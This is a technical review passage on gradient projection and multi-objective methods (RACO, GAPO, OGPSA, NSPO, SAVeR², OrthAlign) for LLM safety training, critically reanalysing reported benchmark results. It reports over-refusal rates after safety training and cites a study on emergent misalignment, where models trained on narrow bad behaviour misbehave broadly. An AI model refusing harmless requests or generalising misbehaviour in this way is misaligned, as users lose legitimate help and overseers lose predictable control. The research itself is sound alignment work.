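These results measure how strongly the model preferred the right summary under each objective, as the average of σ(log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)) over 2,000 held-out pairs. When the objectives rank the two summaries in opposite orders, their scores on that pair add up to 1, so a gain on one is an equal loss on the other. Any joint gain must have come from pairs where the better summary was also the shorter one. The model may have learned more from those pairs with RACO, but RACO can't have reduced the conflict on pairs where the objectives disagree.

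A second test on quality and faithfulness is more informative because it scored summaries the models wrote. Two small judge models rated summaries of 2,000 posts, and RACO again had the better trade-off curve. Its lead was largest when one objective had 80 per cent of the weight.

Clipping also mattered most when the weights were this unequal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, CAGrad without clipping put a large correction weight on the minor objective, and adding clipping improved the held-out scores on both objectives. In the two-prompt example, by contrast, clipping helped only the major objective.

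### RACO on safety

For the safety test on BeaverTails, Chen and colleagues replaced Llama with Gemma 3, training the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. They used separate models to score the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. RACO had a better trade-off between the two overall, and was the only method that consistently improved it on Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct.

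When harmlessness had a high weight, however, RACO's answers scored slightly lower on harmlessness but much higher on helpfulness than answers from the methods that optimized most strongly for harmlessness. This may be a good tradeoff for a general assistant, but a developer who sets a high weight on harmlessness may not want it.

In one published example, a user announced a plan to break someone's bicycle brakes "so he can disappear". The Gemma base model trained with AMoPO, with 80 per cent of the weight on helpfulness, called this a great plan. With the same weighting, the RACO model told the user not to do it, said it was illegal and suggested talking to the person.

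GPT-5.1 also compared the methods' answers, under instructions to put harmlessness first. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53 and 77 per cent of comparisons against each baseline on each model. With a weight of 0.2, it won less than half in three cases, with a low of 43 per cent on Qwen3-4B-Base. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 83 prompts. If the set was that small, a win rate anywhere between about 40 and 60 per cent could come from two equally good methods.

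RACO also had a setting to tune, c, with no equivalent in the plain weighted sum. Chen and colleagues used 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the base models. Some of RACO's advantage may therefore come from this tuning.

### Rescaling the gradients first

GAPO and MGDA-Decoupled both start from MGDA and try to fix its bias towards objectives with small gradients. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest average. Dividing by length turns the example's gradients into (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and their shortest average is (0.2, 0.4). A step of size 0.1 lowers the first loss by 0.02 and the second by 0.10. Each loss now falls in proportion to the length of its original gradient.

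With only two objectives, this version of GAPO rescales both gradients to length 1 and averages them equally, because equal weights give the shortest weighted average of two vectors of that length. A variant called P-GAPO lets the user choose the weights, but it no longer guarantees that both objectives improve. In the example, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give the update (−0.28, 0.64), which makes the first objective worse.

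Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Mistral-7B model on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows average scores on the test prompts and the share of harmless answers.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5 |
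| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8 |

The model trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO scored better than MGDA on both objectives, which supports the criticism of MGDA for making equal progress on each objective. Safe RLHF barely changed harmlessness, probably because the starting model already almost met the method's limit on harm.

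The same two reward models supplied both the training signal and these scores, so the model may have learned to exploit their errors. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, also judged GAPO's answers better than Safe RLHF's. P-GAPO did better than a plain weighted sum of rewards in most cases when the weights were fairly even (0.4 and 0.6), but slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8. RACO's advantage was largest at such uneven weights, so the two studies' results differ on when handling conflict helps most, though the studies also used different models and training algorithms.

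In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) argue that dividing each gradient by its length discards useful information, because it treats a nearly finished objective and a neglected one alike. Their method instead divides each gradient by its loss, finds the weights that give the shortest weighted average of the results, and applies these weights to the original gradients. An objective gets more weight if its gradient is small relative to its loss, which suggests that it still needs much improvement.

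The first test of MGDA-Decoupled used two invented losses that reach their minimum at the same point, one of them with a steep, curved valley. MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of that point in 265 steps, compared with 319 when dividing by length and 1,201 with equal weights. Plain MGDA stalled in the valley. Because the two losses share a minimum, this example tests only avoidable interference.

When the gradients conflict, MGDA-Decoupled can make an objective worse. Suppose the losses in the running example are 0.6 and 0.3. The method then gives g₁ a weight of 0.94 and g₂ a weight of 0.06, and the update is (0.75, 0.25). Its inner product with g₂ is −1.27, so the second loss rises. The weights are guaranteed to improve both objectives only if the update is the combination of rescaled gradients, and the method uses a different update. If the two losses are equal, the result is the same as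 MGDA's and the problem disappears.

The measured gains on language models were small. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the highest-rated answer in the dataset. The table shows overall wins minus losses, in percentage points.

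| Training | Gemma-2-2b-it | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled was the only method whose overall gain over the starting model was statistically significant. It beat equal weights by about 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen, but the researchers did not report whether those differences were significant.

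The objectives in the experiment also conflicted little, since none of them was harmlessness, and honesty and truthfulness overlap. Vári-Kakas and colleagues add that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model pulls all the gradients in a shared direction, especially at the high penalty strength they used (β = 0.5). Weak conflict may also explain why methods that combine gradients did little to prevent interference in Lu and Jiang's mathematics tests.

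### The cost of separate gradients

All these methods need a separate gradient for each objective, which normally takes one backward pass per objective. A backward pass works back through the network from the loss to compute the gradient, and usually takes longer than producing the output. Sener and Koltun estimate that running a backward pass for each objective multiplies training time by roughly the number of objectives.

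The extra time is smaller if each objective has its own preference pairs, because training on a weighted sum of losses also requires processing all of them. Memory is then the main extra requirement. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each stored gradient takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Finding the weights adds little computation; with four objectives, Vári-Kakas and colleagues found the amount negligible compared with the passes through the network.

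Researchers have proposed several shortcuts:

- Sener and Koltun need only one backward pass if the network has a shared part followed by a separate output for each task. This doesn't carry over directly to a language model whose objectives all judge the same output.
- Liu and colleagues compute separate gradients for only a sample of the objectives at each step, along with the overall average. CAGrad's convergence guarantee still holds, but this saves little with only two or three objectives.
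- GAPO uses only the gradients of the model's last layer to choose the weights. A combination that improves both objectives for that layer may still make one of them worse when applied to the whole model.

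## Projecting safety updates away from general abilities

The alignment tax is the general ability that a model loses in safety training. PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad give objectives equal priority and look for an update that suits both. One-sided protection instead gives priority to general ability, by restricting safety updates to directions that leave it unchanged.

In the running example, let g₁ = (1, 0) be the gradient for general ability and g₂ = (−3, 4) the gradient for safety. Removing the component of g₂ along g₁ leaves (0, 4). A step of −0.1 · (0, 4) lowers the safety loss by 1.6 and leaves the general-ability loss unchanged. Without projection, a step of −0.1 · g₂ would lower the safety loss by 2.5 but raise the general-ability loss by 0.3. Projection keeps 64 per cent of the first-order progress on safety.

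This fraction depends only on the angle θ between the two gradients. If g̃₂ is the projected gradient, then

g₂·g̃₂ / ‖g₂‖² = 1 − (g₁·g₂)² / (‖g₁‖² ‖g₂‖²) = 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ

Here cos θ is −3/5, so projection keeps 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 of the progress. When the gradients are at right angles, it keeps all of it. At 150 degrees it keeps a quarter, and at 170 degrees only 3 per cent. If a method protects several directions, θ is the angle between the safety gradient and the whole protected subspace, so adding a direction can reduce the remaining progress but never increase it.

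The idea comes from continual learning, which studies how to train a network on new tasks without making it forget old ones. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores examples from earlier tasks and alters an update only if it would raise the loss on them. Gradient projection memory (GPM) stores the main directions of each layer's inputs on earlier tasks and keeps new updates orthogonal to them.

A developer could also protect general ability by giving safety less weight, but that weakens the whole safety gradient, including the part that doesn't harm general ability. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares this approach with projection for reducing over-refusal. Halving the weight on harmful examples made the model answer more harmless requests, but lowered its scores on two safety tests from 0.96 and 0.98 to 0.86 and 0.88. Projecting out a refusal subspace,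 found by SVD, reduced over-refusal about as much and kept the safety scores at 0.95 and 0.98.

### OGPSA: protecting a few gradients

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, introduced OGPSA, short for orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment. It uses a small reference dataset for each general ability and protects the gradient of the loss on that dataset. Training works as follows:

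1. Every K steps, draw a batch from each reference dataset and compute its gradient.
2. Turn these gradients into orthogonal directions of length 1, using the Gram-Schmidt process. It takes the gradients in order, subtracts from each one the parts along the directions already found, and rescales what remains. If almost nothing remains, it drops that gradient.
3. At every step, compute the safety gradient g and replace it with g − UUᵀg, where the columns of U are the directions from line 2.
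4. Update the weights with the result.

Suppose the reference gradients are (2, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Scaling the first to unit length gives the direction (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the part of the second along that direction leaves (0, 3, 0), which scales to (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the parts of a safety gradient (3, −1, 2) along these two directions leaves (0, 0, 2).

Sun and colleagues prove that OGPSA's step lowers the safety loss fastest among all steps of the same length that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order. But OGPSA removes overlap between the gradients even when that overlap would help. If the safety gradient in the running example were (3, 4), following it would lower both losses, but OGPSA would still reduce it to (0, 4).

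The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. For each prompt, the preferred answer was a refusal written by GPT-4o mini, and the rejected answer was the dataset's most unsafe answer to that prompt. They trained some models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means imitating the preferred answers, some with DPO, and some with SFT followed by DPO. OGPSA protected two directions, estimated from 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.

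### What OGPSA's "Avg. Gain" measures

After SFT and DPO, OGPSA raised "Avg. Gain" from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent on Llama and from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent on Qwen. Avg. Gain is the mean relative change from the released model across ten benchmarks, so a benchmark on which the released model scored close to zero can dominate it. The table gives the Llama scores in per cent, and the last column shows how many points each benchmark contributed to the rise in Avg. Gain.

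| Benchmark | Released model | SFT then DPO | With OGPSA | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (unsafe prompts refused) | 88.50 | 87.00 | 91.50 | +0.5 |
| WildChat (toxic prompts refused) | 15.80 | 59.40 | 45.80 | −8.6 |
| Stereotype (prompts refused) | 89.85 | 72.61 | 88.12 | +1.7 |
| StrongReject (safety under jailbreaks) | 56.59 | 99.87 | 94.48 | −1.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 | +15.8 |
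| GPQA (advanced science) | 22.90 | 26.94 | 27.95 | +0.4 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 | +0.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 | +2.1 |
| HHH (general helpfulness) | 86.61 | 84.53 | 84.98 | +0.1 |
| AdvGLUE (robustness) | 46.30 | 34.51 | 43.73 | +2.0 |

SimpleQA more than accounts for the 13.2-point rise. Its score rose by only three percentage points, but relative to the released model's score of 1.90, that is a change from −85 to +73 per cent. The average over the other nine benchmarks fell from 31.4 to 28.6 per cent. On Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points.

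The average without SimpleQA is also misleading, because WildChat started from a low score too and now dominates the average. Plain averages of the scores are more informative. On Llama, the average of the four safety scores barely changed (79.7 without OGPSA and 80.0 with it), while the average of the other six rose from 43.1 to 47.9, compared with 49.3 for the released model. On Qwen, the safety average fell slightly, from 88.4 to 87.8, while the average of the other six rose from 51.8 to 55.0, compared with 56.9 for the released model. By this measure, OGPSA recovered about three quarters of the lost ability on Llama and slightly under two thirds on Qwen.

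Some safety scores fell. Llama's refusals of toxic WildChat prompts dropped from 59.4 to 45.8 per cent, and with DPO alone, its StrongReject score dropped from 97.66 to 85.89. But Qwen improved on all four safety tests when trained with DPO and OGPSA. An automated attack that searches for jailbreak prompts succeeded against this Qwen model 24 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent after plain DPO.

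Mixing general data into the safety data, the usual remedy for the alignment tax, did worse on safety. After SFT and DPO with 10,000 general examples added, Llama refused 17.6 per cent of the toxic WildChat prompts, barely more than the released model did. None of the ten benchmarks directly measures over-refusal, because they include only the unsafe half of XSTest.

The tax also has causes other than overlapping gradients, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points to training on answers that the model did not write itself. Imitating a whole answer adjusts the weights for every word, including the many that have nothing to do with safety. OGPSA's SFT data consisted of such answers, so training on the model's own answers might have avoided part of the tax.

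### How often to refresh the protected directions

The reference gradients change as the weights do, so directions computed at the start of training can become outdated. The table shows the effect on Qwen under DPO, in a run of only about 78 steps.

| Directions refreshed | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.60 | 1.57 | 63.22 | 73.43 |
| Never | 65.07 | 1.50 | 60.81 | 74.93 |
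| Every 10 steps | 65.04 | 2.91 | 61.92 | 72.93 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.64 | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.79 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.59 | 3.49 | 59.89 | 72.36 |

SimpleQA scores were no higher with fixed directions than without projection. The results were similar under SFT, where the score was 0.79 without projection, 1.02 with fixed directions and 3.61 when the directions were refreshed every 30 steps. But fixed directions gave the best MMLU scores under both kinds of training, so the benefit of refreshing depends on the ability being tested.

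The rise in the StrongReject score is harder to explain. To first order, a projected step lowers the safety loss no more than the full step does, yet safety improved as refreshes became more frequent. The SimpleQA score also ended above the released model's 3.33, although protecting a direction should at best preserve that score. Projection may therefore work partly by restraining training in general, as well as by blocking specific interference.

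Results with different reference data suggest that protecting a direction can preserve abilities its data doesn't test. Under SFT, protecting a direction computed from 200 school mathematics problems raised SimpleQA from 0.79 to 3.44, even though those problems don't test factual recall. Protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.70. Protecting only helpfulness raised it to just 1.16, which fits the idea that each direction protects its own ability.

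OGPSA increased the time for SFT by about 60 per cent, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. SFT with general data mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes. OGPSA also has to store each protected direction, which contains one number for each model weight.

### NSPO: protecting each layer's outputs

Niu and colleagues developed null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO), which protects what each layer computes on a sample of ordinary text without using the loss on that text.

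Before safety training, Niu and colleagues run about 1,000 examples of general, mathematical and coding text through the model and record the input to each layer at every token. For a layer with weight matrix W, these inputs form the columns of a matrix K, and the outputs are WK. If training changes the weights by Δ, the new outputs are

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

If ΔK = 0, every recorded input lies in the null space of Δ, so the outputs on those inputs stay exactly the same.

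NSPO finds suitable changes by looking for directions orthogonal to all the recorded inputs. K is very wide because it has one column per token, so the method uses the smaller square matrix KKᵀ. For any direction v, vᵀKKᵀv is the sum of the squared inner products of v with the recorded inputs, which is zero only if v is orthogonal to all of them. NSPO uses SVD to find these directions and collects them in a matrix Û. It then multiplies each weight gradient G on the right by ÛÛᵀ, which makes GÛÛᵀK zero.

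Suppose every recorded input is a multiple of (2, 1, 0), and one row of the gradient is (3, −1, 2). The part of the row along (2, 1, 0) is (2, 1, 0) itself, so projecting it out leaves (1, −2, 2). The inner product of this vector with (2, 1, 0) is 2 − 2 = 0, so changing the corresponding row of weights in this direction does not change the layer's output for any recorded input.

If every trained layer follows the rule, the protection extends to the whole network. The first layer receives the same input as before and produces the same output, so the next layer also receives its recorded input, and the same holds for every later layer. The model therefore gives the sampled text exactly the same next-word probabilities. OGPSA's guarantee is only first-order, but this one holds however far the weights move. It also needs no refresh, because the recorded inputs never change. If training also altered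 some parameters without projecting their updates, the later layers would receive new inputs and the argument would fail.

NSPO still allows safety to improve. Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step does not make the safety objective worse. The step can change how the layers respond to harmful prompts as long as those prompts produce inputs with some component outside the protected directions.

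### The cut-off and unseen text

The exact guarantee rarely applies in practice, because the eigenvalues of KKᵀ are almost never exactly zero. There are usually far more tokens than input dimensions, and together they touch nearly every direction at least slightly. NSPO therefore treats an eigenvalue below 0.0005 as zero. For a weight change confined to those directions,

‖ΔK‖² ≤ 0.0005 · ‖Δ‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The outputs can now change a little, and more as the weights move further. A change in one layer also alters the inputs to the next, so the errors can build up.

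Adam can also weaken the protection if it rescales the update after the projection. Its first step moves every weight by about the same amount, which would turn the row (1, −2, 2) into something close to (1, −1, 1). That changes the output for the protected input (2, 1, 0) by 1 for each unit of weight change.

NSPO does not guarantee that outputs stay the same for text outside the sample. In the example, the unseen input (1, 1, 0) has an inner product of −1 with the projected row, so its output changes. NSPO protects new text only to the extent that its inputs lie in the same directions as the sample's. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one probably produces similar inputs, so an update that teaches the model to refuse the harmful request may also affect its response to the harmless one, which could lead to over-refusal.

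Niu and colleagues found that changing the cut-off or the sample made little difference to Qwen's general ability. Raising the cut-off a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, changed the GSM8K mathematics score from 82.18 to 82.02 and the harder MATH score from 74.70 to 75.10. Protecting only code preserved mathematics about as well as protecting mathematics did (83.17 and 82.94 on GSM8K). This may be because different kinds of text share most of their important directions, or because this safety training did little damage to Qwen's mathematics in the first place.

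### Safety and ability under NSPO

NSPO trains with GRPO on about 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, provides the reward. It drops the usual KL penalty because the penalty pulls the model being trained towards the reference model, which is less safe.

The table compares NSPO with two other methods. W-DOOR trains the model on refusals while also making harmful answers less likely, and BFPO trains it on helpfulness and safety labels together. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench results are attack success rates, so lower is better. All figures are percentages.

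| Model and training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.50 | 34.15 | 96.15 | 75.44 | 27.55 |
| + W-DOOR | 2.81 | 30.46 | 91.61 | 71.11 | 20.11 |
| + BFPO | 4.16 | 29.73 | 97.20 | 78.32 | 28.10 |
| + NSPO | 0.18 | 16.81 | 93.23 | 76.42 | 27.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.83 | 41.88 | 94.35 | 81.65 | 74.80 |
| + W-DOOR | 0.51 | 15.00 | 75.96 | 57.85 | 37.15 |
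| + BFPO | 11.33 | 34.31 | 95.22 | 83.85 | 74.55 |
| + NSPO | 0.50 | 19.54 | 94.33 | 81.96 | 75.05 |

On Qwen, NSPO lowered the attack success rate on all seven safety tests, and no ability score fell by more than 0.04 points. On Llama, it also improved all seven safety scores, but AlpacaEval fell by 2.9 points and four other ability scores fell slightly. On SORRY-Bench, W-DOOR was safer than NSPO with Qwen but halved the model's MATH score, and plain DPO on safety labels was safer with Llama (14.83).

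These comparisons don't separate the effect of projection from that of reinforcement learning, which most of the other methods did not use. The researchers therefore also ran GRPO without projection. With no KL penalty, it made the models safe but significantly reduced their general ability. Adding the penalty protected general ability but lost much of the safety gain. Only NSPO did well on both, which is better evidence that projection helps. However, none of the 14 tests in the main comparison measures over-refusal.

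Projection slowed training only slightly. Each step took 4.5 per cent longer on Llama and 8.4 per cent longer on Qwen than with GRPO without the KL penalty. NSPO was about a fifth faster than standard GRPO, which also has to run the reference model. NSPO stores a square matrix for each projected layer, but keeps only one layer's matrix on the graphics processor at a time.

### SAVeR²: protecting reasoning during joint training

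Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal dangerous details even if the model then refuses to answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains such models on safety and reasoning problems together. A grader rewards the model for assessing the risk, avoiding harmful content, reaching an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering useful advice.

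At each step, the method computes a safety gradient gₛ and a reasoning gradient gᵣ. If they conflict, it projects the safety gradient as PCGrad does, but it never changes the reasoning gradient. This is GEM's approach with a single protected loss, and unlike OGPSA, it keeps any part of the safety gradient that also helps reasoning. The update is g̃ₛ + βgᵣ, where g̃ₛ is the safety gradient after any projection and β sets the weight on reasoning. With the running example's gradients and β = 1, the update is (0, 4) + (1, 0) = (1, 4), so reasoning improves as fast as it would without safety training.

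That holds only to first order. To bound the rest, the researchers assume that the reasoning loss has limited curvature, described by a constant L. A step can then raise the loss by at most its first-order effect plus (L/2) times its squared length. Projection ensures that the first-order effect is never harmful, so after T steps

lost reasoning ≤ (L/2) · Σ η² ‖g̃ₛ + βgᵣ‖²

where η is the step size and the sum runs over all the steps. If the gradients stay about the same length, halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves the bound. But L is unknown for a real model, so the formula doesn't give a usable figure for how much reasoning might be lost. Like RACO's convergence theorem, it also assumes exact gradients and plain gradient steps.

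Under the squared-sine rule, projection removes most of the safety gradient when the gradients nearly oppose each other. SAVeR² tries to avoid this by choosing which reasoning problems to protect. It draws a pool of problems, scores each by how strongly its gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, and keeps those with the lowest scores. Scoring needs only one number per problem, so the method doesn't have to store each problem's gradient. It then applies the projection to any remaining conflict.

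This selection preserves more of the safety gradient but protects reasoning less. Suppose the safety gradient is (−3, 4) and two reasoning problems have gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their average, (1, 0.5), conflicts with the safety gradient and would trigger projection. If the method keeps only the second problem, there is no conflict and the safety gradient is left unchanged. A descent step of size 0.1 along it then raises the first problem's loss by 0.3 and lowers the second's by 0.1, so the average loss rises by 0.1. The bound no longer covers the full reasoning loss, because it requires gᵣ to be the true gradient of that loss. The published pseudocode also leaves βgᵣ out of the update, so in that version nothing offsets the increase in reasoning loss.

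On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, average safety rose from 44.0 to 92.8 per cent, while average general ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. On the 1.5-billion and 14-billion versions, ability rose slightly. But the 7-billion model got worse at programming, solving about 56 of the 166 problems in LiveCodeBench compared with 66 before. After the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 was trained, the share of test cases in which its reasoning correctly identified the risk rose from 38 to 73 per cent, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

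Projection contributed only part of this. Training the 7-billion-parameter model without the reasoning-preserving mechanism lowered its MATH-500 score from 93.1 to 90.6, and the model solved about two fewer LiveCodeBench problems. These differences are small for tests of this size. Removing the mechanism also lowered a combined score for safe reasoning and answers from 78.0 to 68.7, which the first-order argument does not predict.

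Protecting reasoning did not prevent over-refusal. Across three sets of harmless prompts, the original model refused 4.7 per cent on average, while SAVeR² without extra training on harmless requests refused 47.7 per cent. Adding harmless requests to the training, with rewards for answering them, reduced the refusal rate to 22.3 per cent, while the average safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1. The protected tasks included mathematics and code but not answering harmless requests that contain alarming words, so the projection did not preserve that ability.

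### Allowing a limited overlap

Strict orthogonality can rule out useful updates that conflict only slightly with other objectives. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a looser method called MMPO. It ranks the objectives by priority, with basic abilities first, and applies Gram-Schmidt to their gradients to get a set of orthogonal directions. It then writes the summed gradient as a combination of these directions.

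As the formulas are written, this stage changes nothing, because the summed gradient is already a combination of those directions. In the next stage, MMPO adds instructions to some prompts, such as a reminder to respect the length limit, and computes the resulting gradients. It then limits the real update along each direction to the range between the smallest and largest components of these gradients.

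In the running example, the summed gradient is (−2, 4) and the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the limits are −0.5 and 1 along the first direction, and the limits along the second include 4, the update becomes (−0.5, 4). A step of size 0.1 then raises the first loss by 0.05, whereas the plain sum would raise it by 0.2 and a strict method would not let it rise.

Mao and colleagues tested MMPO mainly on extracting and explaining terms from product pages. On a sample of 1,000 products, GRPO scored 59.6 per cent for completeness and 62.5 for accuracy. Adding only the orthogonal directions gave 63.6 and 61.2, adding only the limits on the update gave 90.2 and 72.8, and adding both gave 93.4 and 74.6. Most of the gain therefore came from the limits. The study did not include safety training, so it is unclear whether a looser rule would reduce the alignment tax.

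### What each method protects

OGPSA and SAVeR² protect average losses, which can stay constant even when an update makes some answers better and others worse. NSPO protects the computations behind individual outputs, so it prevents outputs on the sampled text from getting worse, but also from improving.

| | OGPSA | NSPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Average loss on each reference dataset | Each layer's outputs on sampled text | Average loss on selected reasoning problems |
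| When it changes the update | Whenever there is overlap | Whenever there is overlap | Only when the gradients conflict |
| How far the guarantee reaches | Small steps, until the gradients change | Steps of any size, apart from errors due to the cut-off | Small steps, plus a bound that depends on unknown curvature |
| Recalculation | Every 5 steps for DPO, every 30 for SFT | None | Every step |
| Main cost | About 60 per cent more time than SFT | 4.5 to 8.4 per cent more time than GRPO without a KL penalty | Reasoning data and a second gradient at every step |

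No experiment compares all three, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested OGPSA against GPM, which protects layer inputs much as NSPO does, using SFT on Qwen. OGPSA's Avg. Gain was 6.4 points higher, and SimpleQA again accounts for more than all of that difference. OGPSA led by at most 1.5 points on the other five tests of general ability, while GPM refused more of the toxic WildChat prompts (61.6 per cent compared with 57.6). On this evidence, protecting gradients rather than layer inputs made little difference except on SimpleQA.

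Blocking weight updates along a direction may also fail to control the behaviour associated with it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then misbehave more widely. Removing the relevant subspace from the model's activations during training prevented the wider misbehaviour. Removing the same subspace from the weight gradients left 26.6 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent in ordinary training. This is probably because the existing weights could already produce activations in that subspace, so training only had to change when they did.

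## OrthAlign: learning preferences in turn in orthogonal subspaces

OGPSA and NSPO use projection to stop safety training from damaging general ability. OrthAlign uses it to protect earlier preferences from later ones, so that a model trained first to be harmless stays harmless while it learns to be helpful and then truthful. Lin and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026. In their tests it preserved far more harmlessness than plain DPO, with similar or somewhat lower scores for helpfulness and truthfulness. Their theory does not explain this result, and one of their experiments shows that the preferences still interfere.

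### Used and free directions

Training works as follows:

1. Train the model on the first preference using DPO and LoRA. For each weight matrix this gives an update ΔW = BA of rank r.
2. Apply SVD to ΔW. At most r singular values are above zero. The output directions that belong to them are the ones the first preference uses, and the rest are free.
3. Choose k free directions to release to the next preference, and make them the columns of a matrix Û.
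4. Train on the next preference, replacing each weight gradient G with ÛÛᵀG.
5. Repeat for any further preferences.

Suppose the first update has singular values 3, 1, 0 and 0, and its output directions are the four coordinate axes. It then changes the layer's output only along the first two axes. Let one column of the next preference's gradient be (2, −1, 4, 5). If projection keeps both remaining axes, this column becomes (0, 0, 4, 5), which retains 89 per cent of the first-order progress. If it keeps only the third axis, the column becomes (0, 0, 4, 0), which retains 35 per cent.

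NSPO multiplies the gradient by its projection matrix on the right, so a layer's output on protected inputs stays the same. OrthAlign multiplies on the left, which limits the directions in which the output can change, but the output can still change for any input, including a harmful prompt. For example, suppose a later layer triggers a refusal when the first entry of this output is larger than the third. After safety training, a harmful prompt gives (2, 0, 0, 0), so the model refuses. If helpfulness training then adds 3 to the third entry, the output becomes (2, 0, 3, 0) and the model complies, even though the safety update is still fully in place.

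### How many directions to release

A direction the first preference doesn't use may still affect it once later training starts using that direction, so Lin and colleagues simulate the effect before that training begins. They raise the singular values of k free directions to the mean of the r strong ones, then measure the first preference's reward on its own data. They use binary search to find the largest k for which the reward stays within a set tolerance.

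In the example, the mean of 3 and 1 is 2, so releasing one direction gives singular values of 3, 1, 2 and 0, and releasing both gives 3, 1, 2 and 2. Suppose the reward is 3.0 at first, 2.4 with one direction released and 1.8 with two (invented figures). If the reward may fall by at most a third, the minimum is 2.0, so the method releases one direction.

The reward in this test is

R = average of max(0, log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)])

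which measures how much more likely the model has become to give the preferred responses. It ignores the rejected responses, so a change that made harmful answers more likely too could pass. It also counts any preferred response that has become less likely than under the reference model as zero, however far its probability has fallen.

Lin and colleagues ran the test on 3,000 training examples, starting from a safety update of rank 16.

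| Free directions raised | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 3.72 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.50 | 2.45 | 1.83 |

By default, OrthAlign keeps at least two thirds of the original reward, which here is 2.48. With these figures, it would release 12 directions. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 4,080 free directions, so the tolerance limits the method much more than the available space does.

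The free directions all have a singular value of zero, so SVD provides no basis for choosing one set of 12 free directions over another. It could equally well return any other set of perpendicular directions that spans the same space. In the example, (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) could replace the third and fourth axes. Releasing the first of these would keep 89 per cent of the progress on the new preference, while releasing the third axis would keep 35 per cent. On a real model, the order of the directions probably depends on rounding errors.

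If the 12 directions are unrelated to the new gradient, they contain on average only about 0.3 per cent of its squared length. Although Adam can partly compensate by rescaling small gradients, OrthAlign may still preserve harmlessness largely by restricting how much the model can learn afterwards. Training in 12 random directions would test this, but Lin and colleagues do not report this comparison.

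OrthAlign's pseudocode also differs from the main text. It applies SVD to the model's current weight matrix instead of the LoRA update, and it averages the first k singular values instead of the first r. The reward figures start at rank 16, the rank of the LoRA update, so the experiments probably applied SVD to the update, as the main text describes.

### What the theorems establish

The theory defines the protected subspace differently from the algorithm. Let g(θ) be a safety score for a model with weights θ, where higher is better. For a small weight change Δθ,

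g(θ + Δθ) ≈ g(θ) + ∇g·Δθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

where ∇g is the gradient of the score and H describes its curvature. Lin and colleagues assume that the curvature is never negative, so the eigenvalues of H satisfy λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The protected subspace contains the m directions with the largest eigenvalues, and every later update must be orthogonal to it.

OrthAlign's lemma states that if ∇g lies inside the protected subspace, then ∇g·Δθ = 0, so the update has no first-order effect on safety. This is correct, but it relies heavily on the assumption about ∇g, which can fail. A score can rise steeply in a direction in which it hardly curves, and the gradient would then lie partly outside the subspace.

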